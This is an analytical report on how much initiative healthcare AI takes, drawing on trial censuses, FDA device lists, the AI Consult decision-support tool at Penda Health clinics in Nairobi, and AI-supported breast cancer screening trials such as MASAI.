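Rokach's largest counts describe how far the testing of each AI has progressed, which is a different matter from who approves its actions.

| Stage of testing | Trials | Share | Can the AI's output affect care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | 3,259 | 38% | No, the AI analyses data that researchers already have |
| Silent prospective evaluation | 1,802 | 21% | No, the care team does not see the output |
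| Interventional decision support | 3,368 | 39% | Yes |
| Routine deployment or semi-autonomous operation | 103 | 1% | Yes |

The figure of 103 is what remains after subtracting the other three from 8,532, assuming that each trial has one stage.

In 5,061 trials, or 59%, the AI cannot influence anyone's treatment. Some of these are silent evaluations, in which researchers run the AI on live patient data but keep its output from affecting care. Such trials have no level of initiative yet. After a silent evaluation, a program that predicts sepsis could be set up to issue alerts, draft orders for antibiotics, or send the orders itself.

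Most of the 3,368 decision-support trials belong under "AI suggests, human acts", but there are two kinds of exception, and the published figures don't show how many trials fall under either. First, Rokach's definition includes AI that gives recommendations to patients. If an app tells a patient to change her exercises and no clinician sees the message, the AI has acted alone in sending it. Second, the stages don't include a separate one for finished work that awaits a signature, so a trial of drafted letters would probably count as decision support.

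Rokach's autonomy scale comes closer to initiative:

| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Nearest level of initiative | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs silently or only observes | None | No total given |
| 2 | Gives advice, and clinicians keep full authority over decisions | AI suggests, human acts | No total given |
| 3 | Works inside the clinical workflow, through alerts, prioritised lists or automated orders | Any of the four | No total given |
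| 4 | Changes treatment without approval of each change | AI acts, human can veto; or AI acts alone | 184 |

The 184 trials at Level 4 are about 2% of the census. This share is a little misleading because the census includes trials in which the AI could not have acted. The 184 would be about 5% of the roughly 3,470 trials where the AI's output could affect care.

Even 5% may be too low, because Level 3 also covers some unapproved actions. In the main text, Rokach describes Level 3 as prioritisation, alerts and the organisation of work. The supplement adds automated order entry and patient re-routing, where the workflow does not require that the clinician be able to override the AI in each encounter. Without a total or breakdown for Level 3, the number of trials in which AI acts without approval is unknown.

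About two thirds of the Level 4 trials concern closed-loop systems for diabetes, which measure a patient's glucose and adjust the insulin in response. Rokach counts 125 of these trials in one passage and about 130 in another. Anaesthesia and sedation account for about 10, breathing and oxygen for another 10, and blood-pressure drugs, nerve or brain stimulation and antibiotic infusion for about 15 combined. These add up to roughly 165, which leaves some 20 Level 4 trials without a description. Rokach argues that these fields share a stable bodily signal that can guide treatment continuously, which few other parts of medicine have.

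The conflicting figure of 6 semi-autonomous trials comes from the stage labels. It should equal 184, since Rokach defines the last stage by reference to Level 4. Rokach blames inconsistent wording in the source data and recommends the higher figure. Only 103 trials fall outside the first three stages, so at least 81 of the 184 must carry one of those three labels, most likely decision support. Endocrinology, which treats diabetes, has only three trials labelled semi-autonomous but the highest proportion of decision-support trials of any specialty, at 52%. The decision-support total therefore probably includes dozens of trials in which a machine changed the dose itself. They would make up at most about 5% of that total, too few to alter the general picture.

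A more serious inconsistency is in how Rokach divides Level 2, although this division would show most directly who acts and who approves. In A1, a clinician judges every recommendation, while in A2 the AI's output triggers a clinical action without mandatory review. But Level 2 is defined as leaving clinicians full authority over decisions, which they don't have if the action goes ahead without them. Rokach also uses A1 and A2 in a separate scale for the AI's role in the trial. They make more sense there because that scale's top category includes any AI that plays an active part in care. Neither the article nor its supplement reports how many trials are in each group.

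### The FDA's list of devices

Authorised devices are closer to practice, since manufacturers may sell them to hospitals. The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which it updated on 4 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the whole list on 15 October and counted 1,614 entries. The list includes 18 authorisations from 2016 and 335 from 2025.

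Each entry is one authorisation, and a manufacturer that updates a product may need several. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six product names, mostly versions of its triage software for different conditions. After merging such repeats, Alshahrani counted 1,195 devices. The list is also incomplete. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and according to the *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, devices whose decision summaries come out late must wait for a later update.

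The list gives each device's name, maker, date and medical field, but not its autonomy, which researchers have to work out from the documents behind each entry. A team at Macquarie University in Australia has done this twice, using the device scale (assistive, autonomous information and autonomous decision). *AI technologies and their application in health care settings* (Magrabi, 2022) presents the results for 49 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by February 2020. *Role of AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Fernando, Lyell and colleagues, 2025) classifies 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023.

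| Class | 49 devices, to February 2020 | 104 devices, May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 23 (47%) | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 12 (24%) | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 14 (29%) | 21% |

The share of autonomous-decision devices was lower in the second study than in the first, but the samples are too small to show that devices became less autonomous. The difference is slightly smaller than its standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, and the two shares would have been almost the same if four of the 14 autonomous-decision devices in the first study had belonged to another class. A safer reading is that in both periods between a fifth and a third of the devices made a decision of some kind, and most devices left the decision to a clinician.

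Fernando and colleagues see the large assistive share as a sign of caution about replacing human judgement, but it may equally reflect how manufacturers write instructions. In the first study, a device usually counted as assistive because its official indications included an instruction to confirm the output or a reminder that the decision was the clinician's. Manufacturers have legal reasons to include such wording. Magrabi gives the example of Cardiologs, a device that identifies abnormal heart rhythms. Under its instructions, clinicians must not use its output "as the primary interpretation".

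### What an autonomous decision amounts to

Magrabi's example of an autonomous decision is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* uses "autonomous" to mean that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. The AI acts alone on one step, reading the photographs, but a specialist still makes the final diagnosis.

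Most of the 14 devices were instead triage programs, such as software that flags suspected strokes, and they set only the order in which scans were read. Under the official indications quoted in *AI in imaging*, a review of the regulation of imaging software, such programs are "not intended to be used as a primary diagnostic device", and clinicians who receive a notification must still review the full images. A false alarm can delay the reading of another patient's scan, and a scan with a missed stroke can stay in its usual place in the queue, but a radiologist eventually reads both.

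Of the 49 devices in the sample, Magrabi counts two that automatically control equipment. One saves an ultrasound picture of the heart once the image is good enough, and the other adjusts an X-ray beam to reduce radiation. Neither treats the patient. The one device that works with insulin-pump data only recommends changes to therapy.

Triage has since become a small part of the list. Of the first 49 devices, 10 (20%) performed triage. Alshahrani found 86 entries under the main FDA code for radiological triage software, about 5% of the 1,614. The comparison is rough, partly because a quarter of the list now consists of scanners and similar equipment with AI built in, and the Macquarie team chose its devices more narrowly. Still, unless some other kind of autonomous device has become much more common, the share of autonomous decisions across the whole list is probably well below 21%.

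No newer study seems to have classified the whole list by autonomy. Of the 1,614 entries, 977 date from January 2023 or later, and Fernando and colleagues cover only the first four months of that period. Other studies sort the devices by different features. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* reports that 57.5% of 1,357 FDA-listed devices interpret images or signals and 28.0% support or predict clinical decisions. Either group could include both devices that need confirmation and devices that do not. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,016 authorisations. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes that scheme as recording the clinical function, what the AI does with data, and the type of data.

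*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at the lowest of five levels, where the surgeon controls every movement, and 6% are at the third, where the robot performs a task while the surgeon watches and can intervene. The third level is one of the few veto arrangements that appear in any count of devices. A robot at the lowest level may contain no AI, so these percentages aren't comparable with the other two sets.

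### Why trials and devices give different pictures

Closed-loop insulin systems dominate the trials at the most autonomous levels but are missing from the first device study, because it included only machine-learning devices intended for clinicians, and patients use insulin pumps themselves. Someone who read only that study would conclude that AI almost never changes a treatment by itself, even though the trials include well over a hundred attempts at this.

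Software that drafts notes and messages is the most common form of "AI acts, human confirms" in the published studies, but it is mostly missing from the counts of registered trials and authorised devices. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), an American policy institute, says that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would likely fall outside FDA oversight, though a function that suggests diagnoses or treatments could fall within it. Singh and colleagues found no large language models among their 1,016 authorisations. Trial registries include more of this software, and Rokach's count of trials with clinical text rose from 36 in 2018 to 252 in 2025. However, many hospitals introduce language models as quality improvement, which does not require them to register a trial, so thousands of doctors at a hospital could approve drafts every day without adding to either count.

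Registered trials and authorised devices also overlap very little. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered prospective trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to one. This search will miss trials whose entries don't name the product. A device with no registered trial may still have been tested. Alshahrani cites a count by Windecker and colleagues that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Even if Lunde missed most of the links, the trials could not serve as a sample of marketed devices, because universities and other non-profit bodies sponsor 83% of the trials in Rokach's census, and many of the programs they test will never become products.

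The mix of medical fields differs so much between the FDA's list and Rokach's census that at least one set of labels looks wrong. Radiology accounts for 76% of the FDA's list. In Rokach's census, ear, nose and throat medicine (ENT) leads with 1,994 trials, nearly a quarter of the total, which Rokach attributes to the use of AI with endoscopes and in hearing tests. The FDA's list has only one entry from its ENT panel. Rokach used keywords to settle unclear specialties, and a careless search for "ENT" would also find "patient" and "treatment". This explanation is a guess, but the ENT figure and the other labels from the same process need checking before anyone relies on them.

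### Counting use

As with papers, each trial and each device counts once, however many patients it reaches. If one hospital used an autonomous program on 200 patients a year, while a suggestion program read a million X-rays across the country, each program would count as one device on the FDA's list. An authorised device may also have no users, and Alshahrani notes that the list records permission to sell, not adoption.

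Measuring use would first require choosing whether to count actions or patients. A closed-loop system adjusts treatment repeatedly, so one patient may receive a thousand adjustments, without anyone approving each one, in the time it takes another to have a single X-ray. AI that acts without approval might already be the most common kind in medicine if we count actions, but it almost certainly isn't if we count patients. A figure for how often AI acts alone therefore means little unless the unit is given.

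The best data on use so far come from American insurance claims, because some AI services have their own billing codes. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues) tracked these codes when the FDA had authorised just over 500 AI devices, and found that only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. These are at different levels, because the coronary software calculates a figure for a physician to interpret, while the retinal software reads the images without a physician. Autonomous reading was one of the two most billed uses of medical AI, although few authorised devices work in a comparable way.

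AI-based screening for diabetic retinopathy is heavily billed, but few patients receive it. A longitudinal analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* found that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but this figure doesn't show how many patients they screen.

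Insurance claims leave out most healthcare AI. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, a study of privately insured Americans, looks for 11 AI services, while the FDA's list has 1,195 devices. Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers people over 65, approved payment for 23 services at some point between 2018 and 2023. Even for those, a count of paid claims would miss most of the work radiologists billed for, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. A hospital that buys triage software from its own budget may never submit a claim for it, and AI built into a scanner is even harder to find in claims.

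Billing codes could still become the first measure of how often each level is used, because some name the class of software. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists codes for an "assistive" assessment of heart tracings, an "augmentative" analysis of coronary blood flow, and a remote "autonomous" system that recommends insulin doses. The insulin system would fall under "AI suggests, human acts" despite its label, because it only recommends the dose. Revised definitions of the classes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the American Medical Association's *How CPT codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, so a jump that month in services billed as augmentative could come entirely from the new wording.

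## A suggestion system in Nairobi primary care

By most counts, the most common kind of healthcare AI makes suggestions and leaves clinicians to act. AI Consult, a tool used at clinics in Nairobi, is a good example because researchers have studied it with real patients, including in a randomised trial. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most patients at the clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor.

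The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but some clinicians skipped the tool when they felt confident (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians who were confident but wrong would not ask for help, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically.

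### From the notes to the alert

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second version works. The clinical officer examines the patient and types her findings into the electronic record. Five fields trigger a check: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. When she finishes typing in one of them and moves on, the record sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

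| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing; she may open the advice or ignore it |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that interrupts her work | View and acknowledge it; she may then leave her plan as it was |

Even a red alert does not itself change the diagnosis or prescription. Acknowledging it only closes the pop-up, and the officer must go back and make any change herself. If she does, the check runs again on the new entry. All three colours therefore belong under "AI suggests, human acts". The officer also writes down her own view of each step before the model comments on it, so this is a form of AI-follow assistance.

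Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert from the tool to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She was free to ignore the alert, but she listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's advice helpful and says the rest is seldom wrong.

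### Keeping the alerts worth reading

Clinicians who get too many trivial warnings start to dismiss them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda mainly tried to prevent this by adjusting which problems trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger one because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. Gaps in the patient's history also did at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant taking far longer histories than the clinics were used to, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

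Other problems came from the software around the model. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on notes the clinician was still typing, causing a string of pop-ups. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

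### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

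The first month was a settling-in period with some training. From March, Penda pushed clinicians to use the tool. The table shows the relative reduction in errors among clinicians who had the tool.

| Type of error | First month | From March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

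From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the panel found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these high error rates and a non-standard measure of error may have inflated the gains.

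The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment), but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious problem is that they graded notes without seeing the patients, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Longer notes can't easily explain the whole result, because clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medication less often. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

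Patients reported no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but that difference could easily be chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, and their answers may be a poor measure of care. For example, patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

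### Getting clinicians to act

Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check on some part of the visit still gave a red result, indicating a serious problem. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't.

The cause was partly technical. The tool had slowed down as more clinicians used it, and red alerts did not always appear. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medication. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians to type during the visit and appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool. It also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Because the software improved at around the time the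 coaching began, the study can't separate their effects.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check on some part came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. However, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back. Use may fade more widely without sustained effort to promote it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot of a similar system in an emergency department, where use declined steadily over four weeks.

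An infant who came in during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen later died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing, but Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version had raised red alerts that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable.

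### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that began four days after the first study ended and was designed mainly to measure patient benefit. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

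Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew unevenly on the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the figure refers to the adjusted odds, and the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

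The trial did not show that patients did better with the tool, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because Penda had offered the first version at all its clinics the year before, and officers in the control group may have kept what they learned from it.

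The trial did confirm the improvement in the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations. The odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore left a good deal of sound advice unused. This is automation neglect, which researchers have also studied in radiologists.

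### When the suggestion is wrong

Clinicians also accept bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when the tool still gave advice only on request. In 115 of them (7.8%), the advice was potentially harmful, most often because it recommended an unsuitable medication. In 58% of those cases, at least part of the harmful advice ended up in the final notes. Officers acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

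Officers were more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice, but some of that gap probably reflects the effort involved rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated most serious, in most of them the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer "follows" an endorsement by doing nothing, whereas following a correction means changing the plan. The safeguard is still weak in these cases, because a model that repeats the officer's mistake gives her no reason to look again. A green tick can have the same effect, and in the 2025 study the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last check on treatment was green.

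In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured how much wrong advice misleads doctors. They used written cases because researchers can't deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

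Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of about 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If performance on those cases was unaffected, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores on the other cases by about 28 points.

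This is strong evidence that training does not make doctors immune to bad advice, but the loss does not measure only automation bias. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial had no group working without AI. Some of the loss may come from not receiving correct advice rather than from being misled. The setting also differed from Nairobi, where the officer sees the patient in person and records her own findings before the tool responds.

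Warning clinicians about the reliability of the AI's advice may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, again with errors in half of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Unlike the Nairobi colours, which grade the clinician's work, these graded the AI's. The group that saw them scored 7.6 points higher.

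Penda's managers track red alerts to get clinicians to respond, but this also gives officers a reason to clear alerts they disagree with. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, despite having recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medication down. If the clinician was right, keeping the injections would have meant a worse left-in-red rate. Only about 4% of the red alerts in the trial were unsafe or inappropriate, so patients would probably gain overall if officers followed more of them. But to avoid acting on a bad alert, an officer has to examine the patient, form her own view and be willing to leave the alert red.

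## Breast screening, where one AI task is done at several levels

The AI at the Nairobi clinics worked at one level, whatever the colour of the alert. In breast screening, researchers have tried AI at several levels on the same task, reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). This allows a comparison of the levels within one kind of medicine.

Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's scan independently. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for more tests. In Denmark, screening finds cancer in fewer than 7 of every 1,000 women, according to Vejborg's *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). Radiologists, who are in short supply, therefore spend most of their reading time on normal scans. Programmes want AI to save some of that time and to find more cancers.

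### Four ways to use AI on a mammogram

Screening software typically gives each scan a risk score and can mark suspicious spots. The arrangements differ in how the programme uses the score and the marks.

| Arrangement | Who can overrule whom | What happens by default | Level of initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks shown to the radiologist | The radiologist can ignore any mark | No result until a radiologist reads the scan | AI suggests, human acts |
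| AI as second reader | Radiologists settle disagreements between the AI and the first reader | If the AI and one radiologist both find the scan normal, no second radiologist looks | AI suggests, human acts, provided that humans settle disagreements |
| AI sorts scans into single or double reading | Radiologists decide on recall; the AI decides how many of them read the scan | A low score means one reader instead of two | AI suggests the diagnosis but acts on the number of readers |
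| AI clears low-risk scans | Nobody reviews a cleared scan, so nobody can overrule the AI | The woman gets a normal result | AI acts alone on cleared scans |

Showing radiologists the AI's marks changes their work least. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which readers found 86% of cancers with AI and 83% without it. They correctly cleared 79% of healthy women with AI and 77% without it, and reading took about as long either way. In Korea's national programme, one radiologist reads each scan, and a study there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But each scan still needs as many readers as before, so showing the marks does little to relieve a shortage of radiologists.

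Using AI as the second reader halves the number of human readings, but settling disagreements can take up some of the time this saves radiologists. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found that the effect on disagreements varied widely. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, 21% fewer cases went to a consensus meeting when AI replaced one radiologist. In two simulations on old scans, disagreements rose to about four times their usual number. The effect depends largely on the threshold, the score above which the AI counts a scan as abnormal, because a low threshold gives radiologists many false alarms to discuss.

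A programme could avoid this extra work by recalling every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags. The AI would then act alone on scans that only it flags, because nobody could overrule it. In a German simulation of this rule, up to 25% of women would have been recalled, compared with 13% under ordinary double reading. A consensus meeting, which this rule omits, would have removed some of those recalls.

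### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They later excluded 19, leaving 105,915.

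The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, and Sossavi and colleagues give the rules that followed from the score:

- For scores 1 to 7, one radiologist read the scan without AI marks.
- For scores 8 and 9, one radiologist read the scan with the marks.
- For score 10, two radiologists read the scan with the marks.
- In the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists recalled the woman unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

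These rules combined three levels of initiative in one workflow. The AI's marks were suggestions. The rule for the riskiest 1% was close to "AI acts, human can veto", because the woman was recalled unless a radiologist found a reason not to. The AI set the number of readers without anyone's approval, although a radiologist could bring in colleagues by asking for a consensus discussion. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI could not give a normal result by itself.

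The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, almost exactly what the rules imply. Score 10 corresponds to the riskiest tenth of scans. If those scans get two readings and the rest get one, radiologists do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. An AI that scored scans at random would have saved the same amount of work, so the trial had to establish whether radiologists would miss more cancers.

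*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes three analyses. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was larger in the full trial and unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome in the full trial | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
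|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Some of the cancers found may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate alone does not show that screening has improved. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

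The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", so the trial narrowly passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is the trial's best estimate, but the result is also compatible with no reduction.

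With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, about one in seven of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening round. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the interval-cancer estimate is imprecise. Radiologists might have found many of the others at the next screening, when they would have been larger, and some might never have needed treatment. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

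The trial is strong evidence that a programme can replace most second readings with this kind of sorting and still find at least as many cancers. It doesn't show which part of the workflow produced the gain, because the two groups differed in how many radiologists read the scans, whether those radiologists saw the AI's marks, and whether a very high score led to recall by default.

### Clearing scans with no human reader

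In MASAI, radiologists still read tens of thousands of scans that the AI considered low-risk. Clearing those scans automatically would save much more work. The strongest evidence on this is *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a trial with 31,301 women in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba. On every woman's scan, the researchers compared standard double reading with a strategy in which the AI's low-risk scans counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

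The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, but its recall rate was 14.8% higher and did not meet the criterion for non-inferiority. Both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, the cancer detection and recall rates stayed about the same, and the workload fell by a similar amount.

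Radiologists must have found the extra cancers in the scans they read with AI support, because a scan that the AI clears never leads to a diagnosis. The trial therefore supports the strategy as a whole, but the gain in detection isn't evidence that clearing scans is harmless. A programme that used AI support on every scan and cleared none might have found even more cancers. Two radiologists also read every scan in the standard way, so no woman in the trial had to rely on the AI's clearance.

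The extra recalls also use up some of the time saved. Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. For every 1,000 women, the Córdoba strategy saved about 1,270 of 2,000 readings. In the comparison group of an earlier Córdoba study, radiologists recalled 5.4% of women. If that was their normal rate, the strategy added about 8 recalls, equivalent to 240 to 400 readings, or between a fifth and a third of the saving.

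Routine screening in the Copenhagen area gives a better idea of what clearing would miss. Since November 2021, AI has been the first reader of low-risk scans there and one radiologist the second. If they disagree, the scan goes to a consensus list, and a radiologist always makes the decision. By the end of 2022, the AI had classed 53,438 of 79,270 scans as low-risk. Radiologists recalled 215 women from this low-risk group, and 14 of the 215 had cancer.

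If the AI had cleared these scans alone, those 14 cancers would have gone undetected in that round, and 201 women would have avoided a false alarm. The radiologists read about 3,800 low-risk scans for each cancer they found, which at up to three minutes a scan is as much as 190 hours. Whether this is a good use of scarce radiologists' time depends on what else they would do with it. Letting the AI clear scans alone would be easier to justify if the radiologists used the time to examine women with symptoms than if the programme employed fewer radiologists.

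A Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations had similar results. If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI scored as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, according to Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The study was retrospective, so radiologists had in fact found the cancers counted as missed.

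No screening programme appears to let AI clear scans without a radiologist. DenseBreast-info, an information site on breast screening, says that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. The site also says that AI is already replacing the second reader in Europe. After the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one Swedish hospital deployed AI in its screening, and Dembrower, who led the trial, said it had relieved radiologists who used to work evenings and weekends (Healthcare in Europe). England is still testing AI in screening. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a three-year trial due to include nearly 700,000 women (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

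### Why good advice may not help

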